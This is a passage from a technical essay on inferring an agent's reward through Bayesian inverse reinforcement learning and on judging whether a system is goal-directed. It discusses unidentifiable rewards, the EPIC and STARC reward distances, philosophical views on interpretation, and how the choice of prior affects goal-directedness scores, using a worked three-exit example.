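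San Martín and González (2010) cite the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Poirier replies, in effect, that having a posterior for every parameter doesn't mean the data are informative about every parameter. Lindley is right that the posterior can still be calculated, but this makes the problem easy to miss, because a graph of the posterior for k looks just like a graph of something the data have shaped.

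The calculation may also fail if the prior is improper. Ramachandran and Amir suggest giving every reward the same prior density, P(R) = 1, when the observer doesn't want to set bounds on the rewards. Poirier warns that improper priors can lead to improper posteriors, and this one does here. The likelihood is the same for every k, and k can now be any number, so the integral of the prior times the likelihood along the flat direction is infinite. More data cannot fix this. The same problem arises in Ramachandran and Amir's own setting, where adding a constant to the reward of every state changes none of the agent's choices.

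Even a proper posterior can mislead. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) compares Bayesian and frequentist intervals in large samples. The identified set contains all the parameter values that fit the data equally well, so for the reward at B it is the range from 2 to 10. An interval that contains 90 per cent of the posterior covers only 7.2 of these 8 units, although the remaining 0.8 fits the data just as well. A frequentist confidence set extends slightly beyond the range, because the observer has to estimate the range's endpoints.

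The effect of the prior fades as data accumulate only if the data identify the parameter, as *Estimation Under Ambiguity* points out. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated identified set and the prior within it alongside the Bayesian result. For IRL this would mean reporting the feasible set, so that readers could see how much of the posterior's shape came from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not do this, but it would be useful to do routinely.

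### Spread between classes and within them

The total spread of the posterior is the spread between classes plus the average spread within them. Entropy measures both in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. For simplicity, this example assumes a perfect agent and considers only the order in which it ranks the three exits. The six possible rankings are equally likely at first, so their entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The rankings B, A, C and B, C, A form one class because both send the agent to B, and the two rankings that start with C likewise form another. Each of the two rankings that start with A has its own class, because the observer of the full policy knows what the agent would do in the corridor.

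| What the observer knows | Between classes | Within classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.92 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| The agent enters the corridor | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It enters the corridor and leaves by B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It takes A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It takes A and would choose B in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Observation can remove only the spread between classes. After an agent has taken A, one bit remains, which disappears once the observer learns what the agent would do in the corridor. One bit also remains after an agent has gone to B, but it concerns the ranking of A and C, and no further observation in this building can remove it.

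The average spread within classes also rises in the table, from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. The spread within any one class never changes, but the average rises because entering the corridor rules out the two classes that contain only one ranking.

The sizes of the rewards add further spread within each class, since a perfect agent goes to B under both (1, 3, 2) and (−1000, 3, 2.9). A Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour depends on the ranking of A and C and on the gaps between the rewards, so the uncertainty about them lies between classes and shrinks with more data. The observer's model of the agent's mistakes therefore determines how much of the spread is permanent.

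### Distances between rewards

An observer can't measure how much the goals in the posterior differ just by the numerical distance between the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir judged their results partly by the straight-line distance between the estimated reward and the true one, which counts an error in k as a mistake even though it wouldn't change what the agent does. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two extreme cases. Multiplying a reward by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite order.

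The solution is to put rewards in a standard form before measuring the distance between them. The result is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric, unlike an ordinary distance, allows two different rewards to be at distance 0, as equivalent rewards should be.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such distance, called EPIC. It begins by removing potential shaping:

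C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for every transition out of s falls by 1. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which also falls by 1, so the changes cancel. The term for s′ works similarly, and the last term removes constant shifts. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposite rewards.

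STARC is a family of distances with three steps. It removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, divides the result by its size to remove the scale, and measures how far apart the two results are. One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy π and replace each reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return of π from s. This shows how much better or worse each action is than what π would normally get.

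In the three-exit example, suppose π tosses a coin at each point. With the reward (1, 3, 2), it gets 2.5 on average from the corridor and 1.75 from the start. Relative to these averages, leaving by A is worth −0.75, entering the corridor 0.75, leaving the corridor by B 0.5, and leaving it by C −0.5. The rewards (6, 8, 7) produce the same four numbers, as does the earlier version in which the agent gets 5 for entering the corridor and loses 5 on leaving. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 1.27. Once each reward's numbers are divided by their own size, calculated this way, two rewards can be at most 2 apart.

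| Compared with (1, 3, 2) | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8, 7) | 8.66 | 0 |
| (2, 6, 4) | 3.74 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| (−1, −3, −2) | 7.48 | 2 |

By straight-line distance, the reward furthest from (1, 3, 2) is one that is equivalent to it for all practical purposes.

An observer could measure the spread by drawing pairs of rewards from the posterior and averaging the STARC distances between them. In the example with k between 2 and 10, the average straight-line distance never falls below 4.6, while the average STARC distance falls to 0 as the data accumulate.

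This separates the two parts of the spread exactly for only some agents. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two rewards is 0 if and only if they rank all policies the same way. The differences between such rewards are the flat directions for a Boltzmann-rational agent whose α is unknown, because its behaviour depends only on the reward multiplied by α. If the observer knows α, they can also infer the scale of the reward from behaviour, but STARC ignores scale. For a perfect agent, the average instead includes differences that the agent's behaviour will never reveal. For example, (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both send the agent to B, but they are 0.94 apart.

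Those differences are useful to track. Gleave and colleagues motivate EPIC with almost the same example, in which an agent has learned the user's favourite state but ranks the other two in the wrong order. The mistake doesn't show in the agent's behaviour until the favourite state becomes unreachable.

### One environment or all of them

EPIC and STARC handle S′-redistribution differently. On the wet floor, a reward of 3 for reaching B and 2 for sliding into C is equivalent to a reward of 1 for reaching B and 8 for sliding into C. STARC gives these rewards a distance of 0 there because it uses the transition probabilities of one environment. EPIC treats them as different because it doesn't use transition probabilities and includes transitions that are impossible in the current environment, since they might become possible in another.

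Both distances limit regret, the return an agent loses by following a policy suited to the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under R₁ of using an optimal policy for R₂ is at most

16K‖R₁‖₂ D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖₂ is the size of the reward, and K is large if the transitions used to calculate EPIC poorly cover those that the optimal policies make. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested.

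Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that a bound in terms of the size of the reward doesn't capture what matters. The numbers in a reward function can be huge even if very little depends on which policy the agent follows. They compare regret with the difference between the best and the worst possible return instead, and show that EPIC provides no bound of this kind. For STARC there is a constant U such that, if R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

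J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where J₁(π) is the expected return of π under R₁ and d is the STARC distance. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance guarantees that some choice between policies would go badly wrong. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC by at most a constant factor in either direction.

Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so optimizing the wrong reward causes no regret. The two results are compatible because STARC distances depend on the environment. In the random environment, all rewards are equivalent under STARC, at least if they don't depend on the action.

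Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring the difference between rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the most comparable version of STARC. Measuring sizes and distances by sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. An earlier distance called DARD, which uses the transition probabilities but removes only shaping, reached 0.782.

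Measuring posterior spread this way can be unreliable when the distances have to be estimated from samples. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues did this in a second experiment, using a simulated robot arm with continuous states. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the original reward and one that differed from it only by shaping, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. The order was right, but the first estimate was far too high, probably because of sampling noise. An observer could therefore mistake a difference between equivalent rewards for real uncertainty about the goal, unless they first measure the distance the method gives for rewards known to be equivalent.

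### What learning about the reward costs

The spread of the posterior is also connected to the evidence that the agent has a goal at all. The connection follows from the definitions, though the papers on goal-directedness don't present it in this form. Bayes' rule says that for any reward R with some posterior probability,

P(D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(R | D)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives

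log P(D) = average of log P(D | R) − KL(posterior, prior)

The first term on the right measures how well the behaviour fits the rewards that the observer now believes in. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the posterior average of log [P(R | D) / P(R)]. It measures, in bits, how much the observer has learned about the reward.

In the introductory calculation with one run to exit B, the three likelihoods were 0.10, 0.64 and 0.16, and the posterior probabilities were 0.11, 0.71 and 0.18. The average log fit is −1.30 bits, and the observer has learned 0.44 bits. Subtracting the second from the first gives −1.74 bits, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, 0.30. The coin's log likelihood is −2 bits, so the evidence for a goal is 0.26 bits, which is the factor of 1.2 found earlier.

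Everything the observer learns about which goal the agent has therefore counts against the hypothesis that the agent has one of the goals in the prior. This generalizes the penalty for not knowing the goal beforehand, which was log₂ 3 bits for a perfect agent with three possible goals.

Flat directions don't add to the divergence between the posterior and the prior. Conditional on a class of equivalent rewards, the posterior and the prior are the same, so the divergence over rewards equals the divergence over classes. An observer can describe every goal in many equivalent ways without changing the marginal likelihood, as long as the total prior probability of each class stays the same.

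The identity becomes especially simple for exactly optimal policies when ties have no probability. Every reward left in the posterior then makes the policy certain, so the average log fit is 0. If there are N deterministic policies, Xu and Rivera's UPS gives each a probability of 1/N, and the score that compares URS with UPS is

log G = log N − bits learned about the reward

| Policy | Bits learned | Bits left in the ranking | log₂ G | G |
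|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 1.58 | 1 | 0.42 | 4/3 |
| Take A (would choose B) | 2.58 | 0 | −0.58 | 2/3 |

With four policies, log₂ N is 2. Going to B is optimal for a third of all rewards, so the observer gains log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits but does not learn how the agent ranks A and C. Taking A while preferring B to C is optimal for only a sixth of rewards, so the observer gains 2.58 bits and learns the whole ranking. Yet this policy gets half the score of going to B, so the agent with the wider posterior counts as more goal-directed by this measure.

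The same is true in the MDPs with ten states and four actions. There, log₂ N is 20, so a policy scores above 1 exactly when it reveals less than 20 bits about the reward, and each additional bit halves the score. Treating a narrow posterior as a sign of goal-directedness would therefore rank these policies in the opposite order to G.

The width of the posterior doesn't show whether an agent is goal-directed. If an agent makes mistakes, how well the reward fits its behaviour matters as well as how much the observer learns about the reward. Suppose a coin decides every turn and the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known α. As the runs accumulate, the posterior narrows to rewards that make all three exits equally good, since only these explain the even split at each turn. The observer ends up nearly certain about everything except the constant k, but the behaviour contains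 no evidence of a goal. The best reward predicts the behaviour only about as well as the coin does, and the observer has to learn that reward as well.

### What the remaining spread means

After the observer has collected all the evidence available in one environment, the posterior may still cover many rewards. This spread has at least four possible explanations, and different parts of it can have different explanations.

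**Ignorance of a definite goal.** Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's reward was drawn from the prior. On this assumption, the agent has one particular reward, and the spread represents the observer's uncertainty about which one. The assumption holds in their experiments because they generated the rewards. If it also holds for the agent that goes to B, then that agent prefers A to C, prefers C to A, or is indifferent between them, even though the observer doesn't yet know which.

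Agreement between different kinds of evidence would support this view. Suppose the agent leaves by C when someone closes exit B, picks C again when it can choose directly between A and C, and stores a higher value for C than for A. It would then be unreasonable to deny that it preferred C all along. Any one of these tests alone would be weaker evidence, because some reward would have explained whichever exit the agent took.

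If every run has to end, no such test can distinguish the reward (1, 3, 2) from (6, 8, 7). The two express the same preferences in different notation, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperature in different numbers. An observer who looked inside the agent and found the numbers 6, 8 and 7 would learn only how its designers had written the goal down.

The observer can establish that two rewards are equivalent without an experiment, by calculating that the distance between them is 0. The result depends on which environments the calculation includes. The two rewards in the wet-floor example are equivalent only until the floor dries, and even the constant k matters if the agent can stay inside the building forever without penalty.

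**No fact of the matter.** Perhaps two rewards describe different goals, but nothing about the agent makes one of them the right description. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) questions the assumption that beliefs must either exist or not exist. He treats beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour, and a pattern is real if it allows a more compact description of the data than a complete list. Two people can find different patterns in the same data, dismiss different parts as noise, and both make good predictions. Dennett thinks that if two sets of beliefs and desires predicted a system's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would decide which set the system had.

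For example, if every run has two decisions, the Boltzmann-rational agent that wants only B behaves exactly like an MCE agent that likes C about a quarter as much as B. Under the first explanation, every visit to C is an error, while under the second, some visits are due to a mild liking for C. Observing more runs won't show which explanation is correct.

The philosopher David Lewis took a different view in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined a man called Karl and asked how far all the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes and desires. Lewis stressed that he wasn't asking how anyone could find this out. The physical facts include everything in Karl's brain, so they can distinguish between interpretations that fit his behaviour equally well. For the agent with three exits, they would include whether it allows for its own future mistakes when it plans, which is the difference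 between the MCE and the Boltzmann-rational agent.

*Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) notes that Lewis always thought the theory needed substantive constraints on what people believe and desire. These constraints play a similar role to a reward prior, since they exclude interpretations that fit a person's choices but give that person bizarre desires. Lewis was so confident in this approach that if someone proved that two different interpretations satisfied every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that some constraints were missing.

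Lewis allowed that different ways of balancing the constraints might favour different interpretations. In a postscript, *Radical Interpretation PS*, he says we could then attribute to Karl only the attitudes that all the eligible interpretations agree on or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them attributes to him. For the agent that goes to B, the first option gives a modest and sensible result: it prefers B to both A and C, and we attribute no preference between A and C. Under the second, it would prefer A to C and also C to A, so an observer who wants to predict anything should choose the first.

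The evidence for this third view would be that rival goals remain tied after every available test, including an examination of how the agent works. Suppose someone opened the agent and found only two instructions, to enter the corridor and to turn towards B. If the agent stopped when exit B was closed, there would be little reason to think that it ranked A and C at all. But later evidence can always break a tie. When an artificial agent's workings are open to inspection, it seems premature to say that there is no fact of the matter before anyone has inspected them.

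A posterior over single, fixed rewards can also be spread out because the agent's goal changes over time, as in the gridworld trajectory where Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its target on the way. Having several goals at once isn't enough to cause this, because one reward function can give each goal its value. For example, it can value both coffee behind exit B and a newspaper behind exit C.

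Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior in IRL typically has several separate peaks, and they recommend summarizing it by its mean rather than its highest point. But if the agent is equally likely to want only B or only C, the mean reward is (0, 0.5, 0.5). This describes an agent that is indifferent between B and C, which the observer may have considered very unlikely. Readers can easily mistake an average over possible goals for a compromise that the agent has made.

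The order of the agent's choices can show whether its goal has changed. Suppose a perfect agent goes to B on ten days and then to C on the next ten. The only fixed reward that can explain this makes B and C equally good. Each choice in the corridor then has probability 1/2, and the whole sequence has probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Suppose instead that the agent wants either B or C, with equal probability at first, and that its goal switches after day t with probability 1/(t + 1), as in Orseau and colleagues' model. The sequence then has probability 1/400. The evidence therefore favours a change of goal over indifference by about 2,600 to 1, even though the agent used each exit equally often, as an indifferent agent would on average. If the agent had switched back and forth at random, the same comparison would normally have favoured indifference.

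## Whether an agent can be goal-directed without an identified goal

Even if an agent's goal never changes, an observer may never find out what it is. The definitions of goal-directedness still allow the observer to argue that the agent has one:

1. Calling a system goal-directed means claiming that "it pursues some reward in this class" explains its behaviour better than a rival account without goals.
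2. This comparison uses either the marginal likelihood or the score of the best-fitting reward, and neither requires one reward to stand out from the others.
3. An observer can therefore have good reason to call a system goal-directed without knowing its goal.

Suppose an experimenter adds ten rooms to the building with three exits. Each room has one door out through exit A and another into the corridor, and the corridor door is on the left in some rooms and on the right in others. The agent starts once in each room and enters the corridor every time, but the observer can't see which exit it takes from there. As in the introductory calculation, the agent wants only one exit, each exit is equally likely beforehand to be the one it wants, and it picks the better of two actions four times in five.

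If the agent wants B or C, the probability that it enters the corridor all ten times is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If it wants A, the probability is about one in ten million. The average over the three goals is 0.072, compared with 0.00098 for a coin, so the behaviour favours a goal over a coin by 73 to 1. Assuming a device with a separate habit for each room predicts the behaviour no better than assuming a coin, because the observer doesn't know any of the habits in advance. The behaviour doesn't distinguish B from C, so each has a probability of 50 per cent.

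Using the best-fitting reward leads to the same conclusion. The rewards (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) can each predict all ten choices with certainty, so each gets the maximum MEG of 10 bits. This maximum does not depend on how many rewards achieve it.

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so many goals that each explain the behaviour only a little can't produce a high average. If the class as a whole predicts the behaviour 73 times as well as the coin, at least one reward in the class must predict it at least 73 times as well. Here B and C each predict it 110 times as well.

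### Some goal or a particular goal

The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956 that "I want a sloop" has two meanings. The speaker may want a particular sloop (a kind of sailing boat), or may just want some sloop or other. Quine found the same ambiguity in statements about belief. Most people believe that there are spies, but few believe that any particular person is one.

The observer of the ten rooms has good evidence that the agent wants some exit, but not that it wants any particular one. They are like someone who believes that there are spies but has no particular person in mind. The argument supports only the claim that the agent has some goal, and does not let us say which one.

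An agent's desire can also be unspecific, which is different from an observer being uncertain about it. An agent with the reward (0, 1, 1) wants to leave by B or C and doesn't mind which, like a buyer who would be happy with any sloop. This goal is definite, and an observer could know it exactly. An observer who can't decide between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) thinks the agent prefers one of the two exits but doesn't know which.

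### The objection that everything has a goal

If every system pursues some reward, saying that a particular system does explains nothing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used this point to argue against inferring goal-directed behaviour from theorems about rational choice. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches, which perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever its twitches bring about and 0 to everything else.

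The *Comment* accepts the argument but says it misses the point. A program that predicts the robot could print "twitch" repeatedly, or it could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and choose the movement with the highest utility. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. The *Comment* therefore proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as maximising expected utility. The twitching robot fails this test, and the reward tailored to its twitches doesn't help, because nobody could write it down without first knowing how the robot twitches.

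The *Comment* also offers a version that depends on the observer. A system seems goal-directed to you if, given your time and knowledge, you can best predict it by treating it as pursuing a goal. In the discussion below the essay, Shah objects that for many people without technical expertise, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asks whether they should worry that their laptops will take over the world.

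This is a good objection to the version that depends on the observer, but it has less force against the one about program length, since the shortest program for predicting a laptop doesn't depend on what its owner knows. The weakness of the program-length version is that its result depends on the programming language. The *Comment* points out that changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a constant, but that constant may be larger than the full description of a thermostat or an agent with three exits, so the choice of language could determine the result for simple systems.

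The laptop also shows that the best available explanation can still be a bad one. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah distinguishes two things we might mean when we say that a system is best described as pursuing a goal. We might know so little about the system that this is our best model, even though it isn't very accurate. Or the model might predict very accurately what the system will do in new situations. We have learned something about the system only in the second case. A factor of 73 over a coin is therefore informative only if we have also tested better rivals than the coin.

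### Limiting the class of goals

Another way to meet the objection is to exclude tailor-made goals from the class. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* cites a literature review by Adam Shimi that identifies five properties of systems with goal-directed behaviour. One is that the space of possible goals must not be too large.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows what such a limit achieves in MDPs where each action has only one possible outcome and only the final state has any value. Some policies are optimal only for the trivial values that make all final states equally good. Suppose a policy always stays in its current state, although it could move to any other state at each step. When it starts in X, it could end anywhere but stays in X, so if the policy is optimal, X must be at least as good as every other final state. The same applies to every other starting state,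 so all final states must be equally good and the policy isn't steering towards anything.

The general theorem is that a policy is optimal only for the trivial values exactly when its choices between final states contradict each other in a chain that links all of those states. This fails if rewards can also come at earlier steps, because one can then reward a policy for whatever it does.

In the original building, each of the four policies is optimal for some non-trivial reward at the exits, because the agent makes too few choices for them to be inconsistent. Suppose we add two side rooms where the agent might also start, one with doors to exits A and B and the other with doors to exits A and C. The corridor already offers a choice between B and C. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its policy is optimal only when all three exits have the same reward.

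With the side rooms there are 16 deterministic policies. Each of the six rankings of the exits leads to a different policy, so each of these six has a probability of 1/6 under random exit rewards and 1/16 under UPS. Their score G is therefore 16/6, or about 2.7, and the other ten policies, which fit no ranking, score 0. A consistent agent now scores above 1 whichever exit it likes best. The statement "it pursues some reward at the exits" is not trivial here, since it is false for ten of the 16 policies.

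The theorem's author calls it a toy theorem mainly because it involves no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. But the theorem extends easily to policies that are only nearly optimal. If such a policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, the values of A and B must be close, though not necessarily equal.

### The zero reward as the absence of a goal

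The all-zero reward remains a candidate however the observer limits the class of goals, unless the observer explicitly excludes it. It is a nuisance when identifying an agent's goal, but useful when testing whether the agent has a goal at all, because it can represent having none.

This is because a policy can be optimal for a reward without being predictable from it. Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, so if an agent with that reward breaks ties at random, it follows each of the four policies in the original building with a probability of only 1/4. An agent with the reward (1, 3, 2), by contrast, goes to B with certainty.

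Xu and Rivera describe UPS, their baseline of random policies, as the result of drawing an optimal policy for a zero reward. Their score for URS against UPS therefore compares an agent with a random reward to an agent that doesn't care what happens. The coin in the introductory calculation also represents an indifferent agent, because a Boltzmann-rational agent with a reward of zero chooses every action with equal probability. Setting α to 0 in MEG likewise gives an indifferent agent.

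The observer should therefore keep the zero reward on one side of the comparison. If it is also in the class of goals, with a share w of the prior, the ratio between the two sides is no longer G but

w + (1 − w)G

where G is the score without it. If w is 1/2, a score of 4/3 falls to 7/6, and an agent whose choices contradict each other scores 1/2 when it should score 0. The zero reward pulls every score towards 1, because that part of the class makes the same predictions as the rival.

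An indifferent agent is only one kind of system without a goal. The twitching robot might twitch once a second for years, and that regularity would clearly distinguish it from a random agent without showing that it had a goal. If a nonzero reward explains the behaviour better than the zero reward does, that shows only that the behaviour has some pattern. To conclude that the system has a goal, an observer must also show that a goal explains the pattern better than simple habits do, which is why Orseau and colleagues use a mixture of devices as the rival hypothesis.

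### The lookup table and the planner

Some people would reject the whole comparison because they think having a goal depends on how a system works inside. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah describes two tic-tac-toe players. One uses the minimax algorithm, which searches possible continuations for the move that guarantees the best result. The other looks up its move in a table that lists one for every position. They play the same moves, but only the first seems to be trying to win. If that is right, a system with a goal and a system without one can produce the same behavioural evidence.

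Shah says the difference is in how the two players cope with new situations. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player is still perfect, but the table loses to almost anyone. He doesn't think internal search is what matters. An agent might search its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, which wouldn't give it a goal in the ordinary sense. Conversely, many humans are goal-directed even though their brains contain no fixed goal that they use to choose actions.

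Shimi holds that goal-directedness depends on a system's complete behaviour, including what it would do in situations that never arise. In his view, internal structure matters because it helps us work out that behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* keeps both a behavioural and a mechanistic sense of the term, and illustrates the difference with two kinds of simple computing machine. A machine whose every step is fixed can simulate one that may take different steps from the same state. It then behaves like the second kind but has the mechanism of the first. By analogy, a system could be goal-directed in its behaviour but not in its mechanism.

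Shimi's reply works for the two players, but reversing the rules can fail to distinguish a goal-directed player from the table. The minimax player takes the rules into account, so its goal is to win by whatever rules apply. A third player might also search but always try to get three in a row. Under the new rules, it would make the same moves as the table and lose just as badly, even though it would still be pursuing its goal. A better test would keep the goal fixed and change how it can be achieved, for example by making one square unusable. The third player would then adjust its moves, while the table would have no entry for the new board.

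In the building with three exits, the corresponding test is to close exit B. An agent that planned its route to B and an agent that memorised it might have the same policy in the original building. When B closes, the planner leaves by its next favourite exit, while the other agent still goes to B. To tell them apart by behaviour alone, an observer has to know what they would do in other environments too. G and MEG both use the policy in a single environment, so they give both agents the same score.

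A large enough lookup table could pass every test of this kind, and a behavioural definition has to accept it as goal-directed. A reader of Shah's essay suggested that creating the table must have taken goal-directed behaviour. The reply was that some goal does pick out the right entries, but that this goal needn't be inside the system. That seems right if the purpose is to predict what the system will do. But an observer who wants to find the goal and change it would need to know where it is, and evidence from behaviour doesn't show that.

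Xu and Rivera mention definitions of goal-directedness that require a "goal slot", a part of the system that represents what it is optimising for, but point out that it is hard to say what counts as an explicit representation of a goal. Their own definition doesn't depend on internal structure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* rejects both behavioural and internal tests, so replacing behavioural tests with internal ones wouldn't answer its objections.

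### Serving many goals or pursuing one

Another objection to the premise that no single reward needs to stand out is that a policy can be optimal for many rewards without pursuing any of them. Someone who saves money and stays healthy is doing what most goals would require, but this doesn't show that they have a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* similarly treats acquiring power and resources as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour, not its defining characteristic, because it concerns the ability to achieve many different goals rather than the pursuit of a particular one.

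The opposite case is just as awkward, because a policy that pursues a specific, demanding goal is optimal for few rewards and so gets a low score. Suppose the corridor in the original building has nine exits instead of two, and all ten exits, including A, get independent random rewards. A perfect agent takes A only if it prefers A to all nine others, which is true for one reward in ten. A random policy takes A half the time. The score for leaving by A is therefore 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, whereas each exit in the corridor scores 1.8. By this measure, an agent that chooses A over nine alternatives looks much less goal-directed than one that leaves by any of the corridor exits.

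Xu and Rivera's defence is that policies that suit many rewards generalise better. They connect this with retargetability, a system's capacity to pursue different goals when someone changes its target. In their view, a policy that is optimal for many rewards tends to remain optimal when someone rearranges a reward, for example by moving it to another state.

But retargetability in the usual sense belongs to the procedure that chooses policies. A planner is retargetable because it goes to A when given the reward (1, 0, 0) and to B when given (0, 1, 0). A fixed policy that is optimal for both of two rewards doesn't adapt to either. It scores well because the change of reward doesn't require a change of behaviour. In the original building, a perfect planner with random exit rewards is fully retargetable, yet its policies have an average G score of 10/9, hardly better than the average of 1 for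 random policies. When its reward favours A, the score is 2/3.

An agent whose favourite is A is at a disadvantage here because of the building's layout. With the side rooms, the agent also has to choose between A and B and between A and C. All six consistent policies then score 2.7, so the disadvantage disappears. Given enough different choices, agents with goals can be distinguished by whether their choices are consistent with one another.

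However, this result holds only if the rewards belong to the exits. Xu and Rivera's URS gives every transition its own independent reward, so leaving by A from a side room can be worth a different amount from leaving by A at the start. The agent is then equally likely to choose either door in each side room, whatever it does elsewhere. The side rooms therefore add nothing to the score, and circular preferences score no worse than consistent ones. This class of rewards is so large that it contains a separate goal for each room, much like the device with a separate habit for each room.

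Xu and Rivera's other defence is sparsity, their stand-in for simplicity. They expect policies for sparse rewards to be far-sighted, since the agent may have to travel far to reach a reward. This is reasonable for large environments, where many small rewards along the way are a poor explanation for a route that consistently leads to one distant place. But sparsity affects only how many transitions carry a reward. It doesn't favour either door in a side room, so it can't restore the link between different choices of the same exit. With nine exits in the corridor, it also leaves exit A with one chance in ten.

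They offer what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies will score low anyway. If a policy takes an action for its high immediate reward, many other policies that take this action will also be optimal in that state, so the policy gets only a small share of the probability. This doesn't work well for URS, because independent rewards drawn from a continuous range almost never produce ties. Each state then has only one optimal action, so a single policy gets all the probability. The argument is more plausible for sparse rewards, which produce many ties.

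Kosoy's measure accounts more directly for how demanding a goal is, because a policy scores highly only if its goal is simple but hard to achieve. MEG uses only the single best reward for a policy, so being optimal for many rewards doesn't raise the policy's score.

Xu and Rivera are right about generality in one sense. If an observer has no idea what an agent wants, they should expect it to keep its options open, because most goals require that. If a perfect agent has one unknown reward drawn from the prior, the probability that it follows a policy equals the share of rewards for which that policy is optimal. The same number therefore measures both how many goals the policy serves and how strongly we should expect the policy from an agent with a single unknown goal. We can't use the score to distinguish between these interpretations, but we often can with further observation.

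Suppose the observer of the ten rooms also learns which exits the agent took. The evidence from the corridor doors favoured a goal by 73 to 1, mainly because the agent must enter the corridor to reach either B or C. If the agent left by B all ten times, the factor rises to about 4,000. If it left by B five times and by C five times, the factor falls to 8, because an agent that wants only one of the two exits would usually give up the same one each time it had to choose.

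An agent that splits evenly between B and C may still have a goal. Suppose the class also contains (0, 1, 1), the goal of reaching an exit in the corridor, no matter which, and all four goals are equally likely beforehand. The factor is then about 33. An agent with this goal reaches B half the time and C half the time, but it achieves its own goal every time.

### What the observer is entitled to conclude

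An observer can have good reason to say that a system pursues some goal in a stated class, across a stated range of situations, without knowing which goal. The observer has to compare goals in that class with rival explanations, including simple habits. The class must exclude the zero reward and rewards tailor-made to fit the behaviour, and the situations must vary enough for one goal to explain different choices. This comparison doesn't establish how the system represents its goal, or whether it planned its route or memorised it.

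A high average over rewards is stronger evidence that an agent is goal-directed than a low average is that it isn't. At least one goal in the class must explain the behaviour well if the average is high, but a low average may mean either that no goal does or only that the prior gave little weight to one that does.

For the same reason, G is better suited to measuring evidence of goal-directedness than its degree. When an agent leaves by A and ignores nine other exits, the score of 0.2 means that an agent with a random goal would rarely do this. The score doesn't show that the agent is pursuing its goal weakly.

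## How the choice of prior changes the verdict

The observer decides how much weight each goal gets, and one who knows nothing about the agent will usually spread the weight evenly. What counts as even depends on how rewards are written down. The three-exit example has so far used three numbers, one for each exit. Xu and Rivera describe URS as sampling rewards over states or transitions, but their formal definition draws a number for every transition. The building has four transitions, one into the corridor and one through each exit, so the formal definition draws four numbers.

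### Four transitions instead of three exits

Let a, e, b and c be the rewards for taking A, entering the corridor, leaving by B and leaving by C, all drawn independently and evenly from between −1 and 1. A perfect agent goes to B if b is greater than c and e + b is greater than a. The first condition holds half the time. For the second, let m be the larger of b and c. The agent enters the corridor if a − e is less than m, which has a probability of

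1/2 + m/2 − m²/8

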